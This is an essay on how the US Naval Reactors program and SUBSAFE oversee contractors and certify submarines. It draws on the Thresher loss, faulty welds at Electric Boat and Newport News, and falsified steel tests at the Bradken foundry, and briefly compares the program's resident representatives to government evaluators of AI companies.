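According to NASA, headquarters had about 380 people in 2003, of whom 300 were engineers. They were too few to repeat all the contractors' calculations and did not normally try. When a design needed closer study, headquarters had one laboratory check the other's work.

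Headquarters also writes the specifications, most of which are secret. NASA admitted that many of its requirements were goals, which engineers often knew they could not meet. The Navy's reactor and submarine safety programs set requirements that a contractor could meet, then enforced them strictly. This makes inspection much easier. If everyone expects some requirements to fail, waivers become routine, and a dangerous one can be approved along with the rest. Rickover refused to let "should" mean anything weaker than "shall" in the program's manuals.

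### Laboratories with one customer

The government owns the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which work only for the program. Navy reactor projects therefore no longer have to compete with other work for the laboratories' engineers, as they did with General Electric's breeder reactor in 1948.

Government ownership also makes it possible to change the operator without losing the laboratory. By 2003 Bechtel had replaced Westinghouse at Bettis, and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary had replaced General Electric at Knolls. A single contractor now runs both. One laboratory usually led each design while the other reviewed it, and the review was probably more independent when different companies ran the two laboratories.

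In 2003 the operators recovered their costs and received a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they gained nothing by finishing early or cheaply. Most makers of key components worked for a fixed price. GAO's *Two Contracts For Nuclear Attack Submarines Modified Under Authority Of Public Law* (1980) explains that in the late 1970s, after a settlement with the Navy, the Connecticut shipyard Electric Boat split any savings on 18 submarines equally with the government.

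| Contract | Example | Contractor's share of a dollar saved |
|---|---|---|
| Costs plus a fixed fee | Bettis and Knolls | Nothing |
| Equal split | Electric Boat's *Los Angeles*-class submarines | 50 cents |
| Fixed price | Most makers of key components | The whole dollar |

A fixed fee gives an operator little reason to be efficient. It makes the most sense for design work, where one hidden mistake could affect every ship in a class. The other two contracts reward cutting corners, so the government has to inspect the work more closely.

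### Representatives who report to the director

Headquarters stations its own employees, called resident representatives, at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. They are the program's closest equivalent to government evaluators inside an AI company. In 2003 each laboratory's field office had about 70 people, or roughly one for every 40 laboratory employees. Each shipyard's office had between six and 20. The six nuclear yards now average more than 11,000 workers each. Many of those workers do no nuclear work, but the representatives can still watch only a sample of what goes on.

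According to Duncan, the representative telephoned Rickover on fixed days, even with nothing to report, and wrote to him every week. The representative's assistants sent their own reports with his letter, and he could not reword them. He could cross out a paragraph he thought trivial, but it had to stay legible to Rickover. If a report contained nothing of substance, Rickover wondered whether its writer was paying attention.

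A representative could tell a company what was wrong but not how to fix it, because the company could then blame him if the repair failed. Headquarters staff who audited private yards similarly avoided wording that might help a company claim extra payment. But by 2003 at the latest, representatives could stop unsafe work at a shipyard on the spot.

The greatest danger was that a representative would come to share the views of the shipyard's managers. He met them every day, and they could always offer reasonable explanations for a delay. Rickover did not let representatives or their families socialize with contractors. He also drew most of his senior engineers from people who had done the job, so a representative who wanted promotion had to impress headquarters. A naval officer wrote in the foreword to Duncan's book that people called the representatives "Rickover's spies".

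The program's representatives still missed things. One site had a series of minor problems, and everyone knew about some of them, but neither the representatives nor the engineers in Washington realized that the manager could not cope with the work.

Headquarters also sent about a dozen people to audit each yard for a week, after giving it a month or two of notice. In a "vertical audit", an engineer followed one complicated job from the first work order through the drawings, tools and materials to the final check. Rickover arrived on Friday to question the yard's managers. He sometimes doubted that the audits did much good, because a less competent manager could soon undo any improvement.

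By 2003, shipyards had to assess themselves before these visits, and headquarters criticized them for any problem their assessment had missed. This gave managers a reason to report their own failures.

### One component from specification to ship

The detailed rules for reactor components are secret, but NASA and *Powering the Navy*, a Department of Energy publication, describe the main steps. This example follows a large steel forging for a steam generator through those steps, using an invented defect.

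1. Headquarters specifies what the part must do, including surviving battle shock and rapid changes in reactor power. One laboratory leads the design, the other reviews it, and headquarters approves the result.
2. Bechtel Plant Machinery, the program's purchasing contractor, orders the part. (Bettis buys the reactor core.) The program's main contractors also approve the supplier's critical processes, such as welding and heat treatment.
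3. The supplier forges, heat-treats and machines the steel. A government inspector watches the critical steps. He belongs to the agency that oversees defense contracts generally, but Naval Reactors picks him and gives him his technical instructions.
4. An ultrasonic test, which uses sound waves to find flaws inside metal, shows a void 4 millimeters across. The specification allows 2. Neither the supplier nor the inspector can change that limit.
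5. The supplier can scrap the forging and start again, or ask to use it as it is. If it asks, the program's contractors work out whether the void could grow into a crack, and send headquarters a recommendation.
6. The headquarters engineer responsible for the component answers through the program's usual system of letters, in which the director settles any dispute.
7. If headquarters approves the departure, the measurements and the reasons go into the record. If it refuses, the supplier has to replace the part, whatever that does to the schedule.

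Naval Reactors holds technical authority over the reactor plant, which is the power to set technical requirements and approve departures from them. Headquarters may let contractors settle trivial departures, but the published accounts give no threshold. Duncan says Rickover allowed no deviation from a standard without a technical review and his own permission.

A part's record must contain "objective quality evidence", meaning facts such as measurements and test results rather than someone's assurance that the part is good. Before a reactor starts up, auditors choose some critical components and check who installed and inspected each one, whether those people were qualified, and where the metal came from.

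At the shipyard, a group oversees testing, with members from the yard, the crew, the design laboratory and the resident representative's office. Its decisions must be unanimous, and any member can stop a test that looks unsafe. The reactor cannot go critical until headquarters has examined the crew and the director has personally given permission.

All this depends on people inspecting properly, which is difficult. *Weld and NDT* (2025), a General Dynamics Electric Boat briefing for its suppliers, lists common faults in inspections. Some inspectors did not leave a penetrating liquid on the metal long enough to seep into cracks. Others changed the settings on an ultrasonic instrument without recalibrating it.

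### Steel and welds at Electric Boat

In November 1978 Electric Boat's own auditors discovered that some of its carbon steel did not match what the yard had ordered. The suppliers' certificates showed the difference, but the yard's receiving staff had not compared them with the orders, although the rules required it. About 12% of the steel of this type that arrived between 1970 and July 1979 did not conform. The yard had used the steel in piping, pressure-containing systems and supports, among other things. GAO's account describes careless checking, with no evidence that anyone substituted the steel deliberately.

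One of the program's engineers noticed a similar weakness while auditing a naval shipyard. Supply officers there checked incoming material, and he warned that they usually lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether the yard was getting the quality it paid for.

The welding problem was more serious. In December 1979, staff of the Supervisor of Shipbuilding, the Navy office that manages contracts at the yard, noticed incomplete welds on an unfinished submarine. Electric Boat's inspectors had already accepted the welds. The Navy then found more incomplete welds on two other submarines under construction, and the same kinds of defects on three already in service. It put one of those three in dry dock and recommended limits on how four others could operate until it knew more.

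The Navy caught the bad welds, but only after missing them on several finished ships. It repaired those that affected hull safety and left the rest, mostly in deck supports and pipe hangers, for routine maintenance. By June 1980 the welding problem had cost Electric Boat more than $17 million.

The yard's general manager at first reported that workers and inspectors had not done what the job required. Electric Boat later said the trouble was limited to a few areas, including the work of four inspectors. The Supervisor's office replied that the yard was fixing reported faults without looking for their cause. In March 1981 the general manager, P. Takis Veliotis, told Congress that Navy designers, inspectors and equipment were to blame for the delays, according to the Congressional Research Service (1985). He also planned to charge the government for correcting the welds, and that plan became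 part of a wider dispute over cost claims.

Electric Boat improved its quality program in October 1980, but GAO's *Cost Growth And Delivery Delays In Submarine Construction At Electric Boat* (1982) reports that the changes did not fully work. In 1981 the yard's auditors still found inspectors signing off incomplete welds. Of 35 shops due for a quality review, 16 had not had one. The Supervisor's office was also behind on its evaluations of the yard.

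Checking signatures is a poor substitute for inspecting the work a second time. A *Virginia*-class submarine can have about 300,000 welds, according to Defense Industry Daily. Suppose 1% of them, or 3,000, are bad. If a yard inspector catches 95% of these and a Navy inspector independently catches 95% of the rest, seven or eight remain. If the Navy inspector only reads the yard inspector's signature, 150 remain. If the yard inspector also signs without looking, all 3,000 remain, even though the records show that every weld passed.

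Dishonest records can go undetected for a long time because no navy could afford to examine every weld twice. In 2009 an inspector at the Newport News yard in Virginia admitted wrongdoing, which cast doubt on more than 10,000 welds on eight submarines and an aircraft carrier. The War Zone reports that a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified tests on steel for submarine hulls for more than 30 years.

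### The welds at Newport News in 2024

On September 27, 2024, Newport News disclosed that some of its welders had broken the rules. Fabey, in *HII acknowledges welding shortcuts on carriers and submarines as lawmakers investigate*, quoted the company as saying that they "knowingly circumvented certain welding procedures", with no sign of malicious intent. Shipyard workers revealed the violations by reporting themselves or calling a company hotline, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine.

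The company brought in its own and outside experts, who confirmed the reports. It first assessed that fewer than two dozen welders had not consistently followed procedure, Janes reported. But Navy Secretary Carlos Del Toro told Congress in a letter dated October 3 that 26 ships were affected, according to *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024). Three were in service: the carrier *George Washington* and the submarines *New Jersey* and *Hyman G. Rickover*.

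The Navy concluded that the faults on those three vessels had no operational impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *At Least One Carrier and Two Subs Affected by Newport News Weld*. The Justice Department opened an investigation, Air Force Times (2024) reported. It is encouraging that workers came forward, and honest workers can catch things that inspectors cannot. But the yard already had the 2009 case to learn from, and routine inspection seems not to have revealed the problem this time.

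### Which office was responsible?

Most of this bad work was outside Naval Reactors' responsibility. NASA's chart of submarine hazards shows that Naval Reactors sets the technical requirements for the reactor plant and checks that yards meet them. Other parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, are responsible for the hull. The Supervisor of Shipbuilding and the yards look for faults in construction. The Electric Boat welds that GAO describes were structural, and the Supervisor's staff found them. The early reports from Newport News do not tie the faulty welds there to a reactor.

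It is less clear whether the steel at Electric Boat went into the reactor plant. GAO's list of affected parts includes piping and pressure-containing systems but does not separate the reactor plant from the rest of the ship.

Naval Reactors probably controls shipyards better than the rest of the Navy does, because it gives far more attention to a smaller amount of work. But it does not publish how many bad welds its inspectors find, so outsiders cannot compare the two. The same companies also do both reactor and non-reactor work, and a yard that tolerates false signatures on a deck support may not be careful about them on reactor parts.

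### What the method depends on

This kind of control works best when the suppliers need the buyer. In 2003 the program had only 30 to 35 critical suppliers, few enough for headquarters to get to know well. Many of them made a large share of their products for the nuclear navy, and many had supplied it for decades. A company that expects to sell to the same engineers for another 20 years has a good reason not to cheat them.

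Suppliers depend on the Navy, and the Navy also depends on them, because it has too few to drop a bad one easily. After an admiral publicly criticized Electric Boat's welds and steel in 1981, the Navy gave orders for three submarines to Newport News. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing said the Navy's stated reason was to keep Newport News in the business of building submarines. Electric Boat remained the only builder of the larger Trident missile submarines, so the Navy still had to work with it.

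The buyer must also be willing to wait. Heavy reactor components take so long to make that an inspector who rejects one late may delay a ship. Rickover would order finished work torn out on suspicion alone. He could do this because Congress backed him and because he ran the program long enough to suffer the results of a bad part himself. He also paid for some protection against delay by ordering extra steel castings, which failed so often that the program had to buy two or three times as many as it needed.

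## What did the loss of USS Thresher change?

Rickover's strict rules about parts and welds applied only to the reactor plant. Shipyards built the rest of a submarine under looser control, although a burst pipe there could also sink it. On April 10, 1963, USS *Thresher* sank on a test dive with 129 people aboard. It was the first nuclear submarine any navy had lost. Experts still disagree about the cause. Within two months the Navy had started SUBSAFE, a program that certifies everything that keeps the sea out of a submarine or helps it recover from flooding. No certified submarine has sunk, but SUBSAFE relies on suppliers' test records, and an employee of one supplier falsified test results for 32 years.

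### The last dive

*Thresher* was the first of a new class that could dive much deeper than earlier submarines. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, its test depth, the deepest it was supposed to go, was 1,300 feet, compared with 700 feet for other American submarines designed since World War II. Water pressure at 1,300 feet is about 40 times the air pressure at the surface.

The submarine had just spent nine months at the Portsmouth yard that built it. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) describes an overhaul that grew from a planned 35,000 man-days of work to more than 100,000. Some of the work was repairing damage from tests in which the Navy had set off 10,000-pound explosive charges near the hull. Workers were still finding such damage in March 1963. During the overhaul the submarine got a new captain and a new second-in-command, and the yard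 replaced both officers supervising the job. In one drill before departure, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

A rescue ship, *Skylark*, stayed on the surface during the dive and talked to *Thresher* by underwater telephone. The Navy's secret network of seafloor microphones also picked up sounds from the submarine, and the court combined the evidence from both.

| Time | Event |
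|---|---|
| 7:47 | *Thresher* reports that it is starting its deep dive |
| 9:10–9:11 | Microphones pick up a noise that could be air blowing into the ballast tanks |
| 9:11 | The reactor's coolant pumps stop running at high speed |
| 9:13 | *Thresher* reports "minor difficulties", says its bow is pointing up and that it is trying to blow its tanks |
| 9:13–9:14 | Microphones pick up a second possible blow |
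| 9:16 | *Skylark* hears a garbled message that seems to include "test depth" |
| 9:17 | *Skylark* hears another, with the words "nine hundred north" |
| 9:18 | Microphones pick up a loud, low noise like a hull collapsing |

The "nine hundred" may have meant 900 feet below test depth. *Skylark*'s captain left the 9:13 message out of his report to shore, and the admiral commanding the search learned of it two days later, when he read the ship's log. The court criticized the captain for the omission but said it could not have contributed to the loss.

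### The court's explanation

A submarine in trouble can drive itself upward with its propeller or blow compressed air into its ballast tanks to push the water out. The court thought *Thresher* had probably lost both abilities. In its account, a pipe failed in the engine room and left a hole between two and five inches wide. An electrical fault, probably caused by salt water reaching the equipment, then triggered an emergency shutdown of the reactor. The crew tried to blow the tanks, but ice blocked the air lines.

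The size of the hole matters a great deal, because

flow of water ∝ (diameter of hole)² × √depth

The court calculated that at 700 feet a two-inch hole would let in 7.9 tons of water a minute and a four-inch hole 31.7 tons. Blowing the tanks at that depth could remove 12.4 tons a minute, and the drain pump 1.1. *Thresher* could therefore have kept up with the smaller leak for as long as its air lasted, but not with the larger one. At 1,300 feet, by the same formula, a four-inch hole would let in about 43 tons a minute, and blowing the tanks would remove water more slowly than at 700 feet.

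The evidence for ice is good. Compressed air cools as it expands through a narrow opening, and any moisture in it can freeze. The court had the crew of *Thresher*'s sister ship *Tinosa* blow its tanks at the pier, and ice blocked the strainers in the air lines within about 30 seconds. The strainers were there to keep dirt out of the valves but were not part of the system's design. Navy crews had tested such systems for only a few seconds at shallow depth, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article, so nobody had seen the problem. A loss of electrical power would also have cut off the air for 10 to 50 seconds.

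The evidence for the burst pipe is weaker. The court had no wreck to examine, and it chose the computer simulation that best matched the messages and sounds. That simulation had a hole slightly over four inches wide. The court warned that "conjecture may be stretched too far and become accepted as fact".

### The warning from the pipe joints

The court mainly suspected that a silver-brazed joint had failed. Brazing joins two pipes by melting a silver alloy into the gap between them. It is cheaper and quicker than welding and can be as strong, but the alloy may fill only part of the gap, and the joint can then pass a pressure test and fail later. Several submarines had already had serious failures of this kind. The worst was on USS *Barbel* in November 1960, when a five-inch joint gave way at about 650 feet.

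By early 1962 engineers had an ultrasonic test that could measure how much of a joint had bonded. On August 28 the Bureau of Ships told Portsmouth to keep at least one ultrasonic team working throughout *Thresher*'s overhaul and to test as many joints as possible. By November 29 the team had tested 145 of the old joints and rejected 20 of them (13.8%). To test more, workers would have had to strip the insulation off the pipes. Portsmouth's managers decided against this on December 4 and told *Thresher*'s captain but not the Bureau.

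*Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that more than 400 of them could have been substandard. The 145 joints were the easiest to reach, not a random sample, so the true number could lie outside the likely range of about 270 to 610 that a random sample would give.

A joint could fall below the standard without being about to burst. In an earlier test of 115 joints in *Thresher*'s hydraulic systems, eight were substandard. The Navy left six of them in place, and all six survived the explosive tests. Senior officers argued that any joint that had been through about 40 dives to test depth and the explosions must be sound. That argument is reasonable if the joints had not changed, but the explosions could have weakened some of them.

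The managers had another warning in August 1962, when their yard tested 322 joints on the submarine *Skipjack* and rejected 22.5% of them. The yard did not report these results to the Bureau either. When the court's president asked whether the results had worried the managers about *Thresher*, John Guerry, a captain at the yard, said he did not believe they had. In November 1962 *Thresher*'s previous captain wrote that the most dangerous condition aboard was "the danger of salt water flooding while at or near test depth".

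After a one-inch pipe on *Thresher* failed at a brazed joint in May 1961, Rickover required welded joints in every nuclear system exposed to seawater, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. The non-nuclear systems did not get the same treatment. His response is good evidence for his methods, since he acted after one small failure while others hesitated after several large ones. But his authority did not cover the non-nuclear pipes, which the sailors also depended on.

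### An electrical failure instead?

Bruce Rule analyzed the microphone recordings for the Navy in 1963 and testified to the court. He believes that no pipe burst before the hull collapsed. In his letter, *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, posted by the submarine veterans' group USS Virginia Base, he writes that the trouble began at 9:09, when the frequency of the ship's electrical supply became unstable. At 9:11 one of the main circuits failed. The coolant pumps stopped, which triggered an emergency shutdown of the reactor, and the crew could neither drive the ship up nor blow its ballast tanks. Rule calculates that the hull collapsed at about 2,400 feet.

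Rule's best argument is the lack of noise. The court had watched a jet of water at test-depth pressure hit an electronics cabinet in a dry dock, and reported "tremendous force, spray, fog and noise". Rule found no such noise in the recordings, and doubts that a crew facing such a jet would have called it a minor difficulty.

The crew seems to have first tried to blow the tanks about a minute before the circuit failed, while the coolant pumps were still running. Rule infers that the crew already could not use the propeller, but he does not explain why. The Day's *'Minor difficulties' enigma remains 55 years after Thresher tragedy* suggests that the stern planes, the fins that tilt a submarine up or down, had given trouble at 8:53, and that the crew stopped the ship to deal with it.

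Another possibility is a slow leak. James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, has studied the case with a team of volunteers. They think *Thresher* was perhaps 20,000 pounds too heavy, from some mix of leakage and poor trim. A two-inch hole at test depth would let in that much water in under a minute, but smaller leaks could do so quietly over a longer time. This fits the recordings and gives the crew a reason to blow early. Bad joints could also have caused such leaks. This is probably the best explanation, though it depends on an estimated weight that nobody can now check.

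Bryant's team got most of its evidence by suing the Navy in 2019. The Navy had declassified up to 75% of the inquiry's records by 2012 and then decided not to publish them, according to Lawfare. It began releasing them in September 2020 after a judge's order, and has now released more than 4,000 pages. The released records do not establish why the submarine was lost. The chart of the recordings that Rule showed the court is missing, and he says the Navy released a different one in its place. The Navy told The Independent that it stands by the court's conclusions.

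The released testimony shows more clearly how unprepared the Navy was for a submarine that could dive almost twice as deep as older ones. *Thresher*'s designers had strengthened many systems from those submarines without redesigning them. Computer studies of how to recover from an emergency at 1,300 feet were not finished until a year after *Thresher*'s last overhaul began, and they showed that the ballast system was too weak. The new captain and second-in-command had no experience with deep-diving submarines. They wrote the plan for the dive, and nobody senior to them reviewed it.

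### The reactor's part

The program does not count the sinking of *Thresher* as a reactor accident. The scram protected the reactor as intended, but it also cut propulsion, the ship's main means of reaching the surface. Naval Reactors' procedures made the loss of propulsion more likely and harder to reverse.

At high speed, the coolant pumps needed so much electricity that they depended on the ship's steam-driven generators. If the generators failed, the pumps stopped and the reactor scrammed. At low speed, the pumps could have kept running on battery power. In April 1961, hours before *Thresher*'s first trials, Rickover and others at a meeting agreed to use high speed for deep dives so that the submarine could accelerate quickly in an emergency. After the sinking, the court recommended low speed.

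The procedure after a scram also required the crew to shut off steam to the engines. Yet Rickover testified that the heat left in the plant could make enough steam to drive a submarine to the surface. Before *Thresher* sank, his office had written a procedure for using this heat but had approved it only for the missile submarine *George Washington*. It approved the procedure for all nuclear submarines after the sinking.

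Under steam power, a submarine moving at 15 knots with its bow 15 degrees up climbs about 390 feet a minute, so it would reach the surface from 1,300 feet in a little over three minutes. *Thresher*'s emergency electric motor could drive it at only about 5 knots. The same climb would then take ten minutes, and the hull collapsed seven minutes after the pumps stopped. Switching to the motor was also slow, because a sailor had to disengage a massive clutch at the stern, as the Naval Submarine League explains.

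Shutting off the steam may have had a good reason, because drawing steam from a reactor cools it, and sudden cooling can make a reactor harder to control. But the submarine was sinking, and the court thought that *Thresher* could have surfaced with almost any single pipe broken if it had kept its main engines much longer. If that is right, a rule meant to protect the reactor may have led to 129 deaths. The Naval Institute's 2023 article on the records says that nothing released by then explained why Rickover's office had not approved the emergency procedure more widely. *U.S. Navy's Thresher Court of Inquiry* (2020), a list of the files released by May 2024, includes internal Naval Reactors correspondence that might explain this.

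Rickover's methods may have contributed in another way. The Navy's chief of personnel, Vice Admiral William Smedberg, told the court that nuclear submarines had too few experienced officers because Rickover had turned away well-qualified captains of diesel submarines. Smedberg respected Rickover's reasons, but the program's careful selection meant that submarines like *Thresher* went to sea short of experience.

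### Taking one valve through SUBSAFE

The Navy restricted all its submarines to 500 feet while it worked out what to change. It set up SUBSAFE in June 1963, issued the certification rules that December and changed them 37 times over the next 11 years. The program does not cover fires, weapons or reactors, or try to ensure that a submarine completes its mission. After NASA had begun studying the program, Sullivan, who was in charge of its technical requirements in 2003, told a House committee how it worked.

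Suppose a shipyard has to replace a valve where a pipe carries seawater through a submarine's hull. A planner looks up the valve in a book of diagrams that mark the certification boundary, which includes every part critical to keeping water out or recovering from flooding. The valve is inside the boundary, so nobody may remove it without a "re-entry control" record. This record states the job and the standard it must meet, and the people who authorize, do and certify the work must all sign it.

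The yard must then show that the new valve is made of the right metal, because a valve of the wrong alloy could look perfect. The purchase contract states the requirements, and when the valve arrives, inspectors check it and its papers against the order. The papers let them trace the metal to the batch the foundry poured.

A qualified worker welds the valve into place, and an inspector checks the weld and records the result. A test team then fills the pipe with water at about 870 pounds per square inch, one and a half times the pressure at 1,300 feet. The valve holds, but the team forgets to record which gauge it used. Nobody can show that the gauge was accurate, so the yard has to repeat the test. Sullivan told the committee that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks objective quality evidence, however skilled the worker was.

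*Thresher*'s pressure-test records were so poor that the court had trouble working out which joints the yard had tested. Even a good test is of little use to an engineer who later needs to know whether a pipe is safe if nobody recorded it.

Suppose the valve's wall is slightly thinner than the drawing allows. The program manager, who has to deliver the submarine on time, cannot accept the valve. Only the technical authority can, which in this case is an engineer the Navy has formally appointed to decide such questions. He has to identify the risk, judge whether it is acceptable, and answer for the decision.

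When the work is finished, the yard certifies that the work complies with the rules. The Navy office that supervises the yard, whose role is similar to that of Naval Reactors' resident representatives, does the same. Auditors check a sample of the records and installed parts, which may not include this valve. The program manager then presents the evidence for the whole submarine to a senior official, who must hear any dissent before approving sea trials. After the trials, the submarine must pass a second review before it can operate without restrictions.

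The Navy keeps the valve's records for as long as it keeps the submarine. Anyone who works on the valve again must open a new re-entry record. Inspectors check critical equipment at set intervals for wear and corrosion. Separate audits examine the yards, engineering offices and headquarters, including how they do the work.

### Three offices that can stop a submarine

Three offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea.

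| Office | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Runs the budget and schedule, and assembles the evidence | Waive a technical requirement |
| Technical authority | Sets requirements and approves departures from them | Trade safety against a budget of its own |
| Safety office | Manages SUBSAFE and audits the work | Change the technical requirements |

Any of them can block the certification until its objection is resolved. At Portsmouth in 1962, by contrast, managers who were already behind schedule could decide on their own to stop testing joints.

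The safety section at Naval Reactors has no veto, and the director settles safety disputes. SUBSAFE depends less on any one person, so it should be easier to copy, but it still needs engineers skilled enough to judge whether a thin valve is safe.

The three offices were less separate in 2003 than the table suggests. All belonged to the Naval Sea Systems Command. The safety office and the main technical office for submarines were in the same directorate, and the head of that directorate certified submarines after overhauls. Sullivan's office, which was outside the directorate, had final authority over the requirements, but an ambitious engineer might still have hesitated to hold up a submarine that his superior wanted back at sea.

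The safety office became an independent organization only in 1985, after the Navy had begun to worry about the program. Its audits and a review by senior experts found complacency "fostered by past success" and found that people were starting to treat standards as goals. In 1963 the court of inquiry had found the same fault at the Portsmouth yard, which sometimes used specifications "as goals rather than requirements". So the rules had not been enough to keep the old habit from returning within about 20 years. But the Navy found the problem by looking for it, without first losing a submarine.

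### How much of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE?

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and has lost one since. At the old rate it would have lost about 21 since 1963, so luck cannot explain the difference.

That comparison still overstates SUBSAFE's effect. The old average includes primitive submarines from the First World War, and submarines would have become safer without any new program. Among nuclear submarines alone, the Navy lost one in the eight years before SUBSAFE and one in the 63 years since. This is also a large improvement, but a single loss is weak evidence of how dangerous the early nuclear submarines were.

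The later loss was USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men and did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, though people often cite the lack of certification as proof of the program's value. If he is right, certification would probably not have saved *Scorpion*, and its loss is little evidence for or against certification. The cause is still disputed.

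The Navy made many other changes after *Thresher*. It gave submarines an emergency system that sends air to the ballast tanks by a shorter path with fewer obstructions. It limited how fast submarines could go at each depth, so that a jammed stern plane would not carry them too deep before the crew could react. It also let crews use the steam left after a scram. Any of these changes, none of which involved keeping records, might have saved *Thresher* even with its bad joints.

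SUBSAFE still deserves much of the credit, because a better ballast system only helps if the yard installs and maintains it correctly. The strainers in *Thresher*'s air lines show what can happen when yards fit parts that the designers did not include. A count of serious floods before and after 1963 would be a better test than a count of sinkings. The court listed flooding on eight submarines before the disaster, but Sullivan gave Congress no comparable figure for the years since.

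### False tests at the Bradken foundry

The worst known failure of the kind of evidence SUBSAFE relies on happened at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington. The foundry, which Bradken bought in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. KNKX (2022) reported that Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests from 1985 through 2017. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. The steel went into 30 submarines.

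Thomas began in the same year that the Navy set up its independent safety office, and no Navy audit exposed her in the next 32 years. In May 2017 an employee in the foundry's laboratory noticed that someone had altered test cards. Bradken reported this to the Navy but then misled it by suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud. The company admitted that this had hindered the investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). A judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison.

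The Navy could have caught the fraud by retesting some of the steel. About half the results were false, so a random sample of five castings would have had a 97% chance of including at least one bad one. A retest might have missed the fault, since steel that fails on one sample can pass on another. Even so, a few independent tests a year would very likely have exposed the fraud within its first decade.

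None of the 30 submarines sank. The Navy requires its steel to withstand extreme events such as collisions, so weak castings might never cause trouble in normal service. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, and it has to keep monitoring some of them. Bradken agreed to install a laboratory computer system with controls against fraud and to create new jobs overseeing its tests. The remedies the Department of Justice listed in 2020 did not include outside testing of the steel.

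## What did the model cost, and what do its critics say?

The program's checks on suppliers and crews depended on constant pressure from headquarters, and for 34 years Rickover applied much of it himself. Even Williams, who calls him a personal hero, admits that people throughout the Navy and the defense industry despised him. Critics also accuse him of holding back submarine design, of shrinking the fleet by insisting on nuclear ships and of taking gifts from a shipbuilder. Some of what they describe probably improved safety, but his cruelty and the gifts almost certainly did not.

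### Humiliation and fear

Much of the evidence about Rickover's behavior comes from a biography by Norman Polmar, a naval analyst, and Thomas Allen. They describe him bullying, threatening and cursing young officers in their screening interviews, according to a 1982 review in The New York Review of Books. He ended one interview as soon as he learned that the candidate's father was an enemy of his, and rejected the candidate. Williams adds that Rickover shortened the front legs of the chair candidates sat in, so that they kept sliding forward. A former chief of naval personnel recalled that many young officers told him after their interviews that they no longer wanted to stay in the Navy.

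Williams defends the interviews as a test of intellect and composure, and says Rickover hated answers meant to please him. Reactor operators do need composure, but rejecting someone because of his father tests neither quality, and the interviews became more cursory and capricious as the number of candidates grew. Humiliation may also have discouraged officers from reporting their own mistakes, which the program relied on them to do. Someone who has seen the director lose his temper over a clumsy answer has a good reason to keep quiet.

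Rickover could also be quick to protect himself. Polmar and Allen report that on the evening *Thresher* sank, he telephoned the chief of the Bureau of Ships to remind him that he, Rickover, had been responsible only for the propulsion plant. That was formally correct, though his office's procedure for shutting off steam after a scram may have helped to sink the submarine. The call fell short of his own teaching that nobody can get rid of responsibility by delegating it.

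In 1980 the Navy began drafting Naval Academy graduates into the nuclear fleet, which until then had taken only volunteers. Many officers saw this as a broken promise, and the reviewer took it as a sign of poor morale. Rickover's manner was probably one cause of the shortage of volunteers, but long absences at sea and better-paid civilian jobs could have had the same effect.

### Allies in Congress

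After the Navy twice passed him over for promotion in the early 1950s, Rickover built support outside it. He sent letters postmarked "At Sea, North Atlantic" to members of important committees during his submarines' trial voyages, and eventually had a machine installed to automate the typing. Attack submarines had traditionally been named after fish, but he began naming them after congressmen, including William Bates, who had sat on the committee that oversaw atomic energy. In return, Congress pressed for his promotions over the Navy's objections. He reached the mandatory retirement age in 1962 but stayed for another 20 years on two-year presidential waivers.

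Rickover's superiors therefore had little control over him. The best defense of this arrangement is that an official who can stop a ship from sailing needs protection from people who want it to sail. Without that protection, Rickover could not have torn out suspect work as freely as he did.

That protection probably did make the program safer, but it didn't have to depend on flattery. The director now serves an eight-year term, which gives him much of the same independence and ensures that someone eventually replaces him. Rickover never let a potential successor rise within his office, which kept him secure but was a serious risk in a program that depended so heavily on his judgment.

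### Did one office hold back submarine design?

Polmar and other critics argue that Rickover's office, which controlled every American naval reactor, was so cautious that it limited the submarines themselves. American attack submarines became larger and more expensive, while the Soviet navy built faster ones, such as the Alfa class.

Speed is expensive. By the cube rule, going from 30 knots to 40 takes about 2.4 times the power:

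(40 ÷ 30)³ ≈ 2.4

If a reactor's weight rises in proportion to its power, a more powerful reactor needs a larger hull to carry it. The larger hull has more drag and needs still more power. A designer can avoid this cycle only with a plant that produces more power for its weight, and the critics accuse Rickover of blocking such plants.

Critics also object to the price. In 1982 a *Los Angeles*-class submarine cost more than $600 million, and even the Reagan administration's large military budget paid for only two or three a year. The Soviet navy already had about three times as many attack submarines as the US Navy. Some groups in the Navy wanted smaller nuclear submarines or diesel-electric ones, and thought the same money could buy three or four times as many. Rickover asked Congress what difference it would make to have 200 nuclear submarines instead of 100, since the fleet could already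 "sink everything in the oceans". That was an argument against buying more submarines of any kind, and it didn't explain why each one had to cost so much.

The Soviet experience is a better answer. The Soviet navy took more risks with its reactors, and fuel melted in the submarine K-27, which, like the Alfa class, used lead-bismuth coolant. Some of the extra weight in American submarines was shielding that reduced the crew's exposure to radiation. Diesel submarines avoid the risk of a reactor meltdown, but they cannot stay submerged for long at high speed.

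Still, the Soviet accidents don't show that Rickover was right every time he refused a new design. An office with a monopoly controls the evidence about its own decisions, because nobody else can build the rejected plant and see whether it works. The Navy once tested water-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors against each other, and learned a lot from the comparison.

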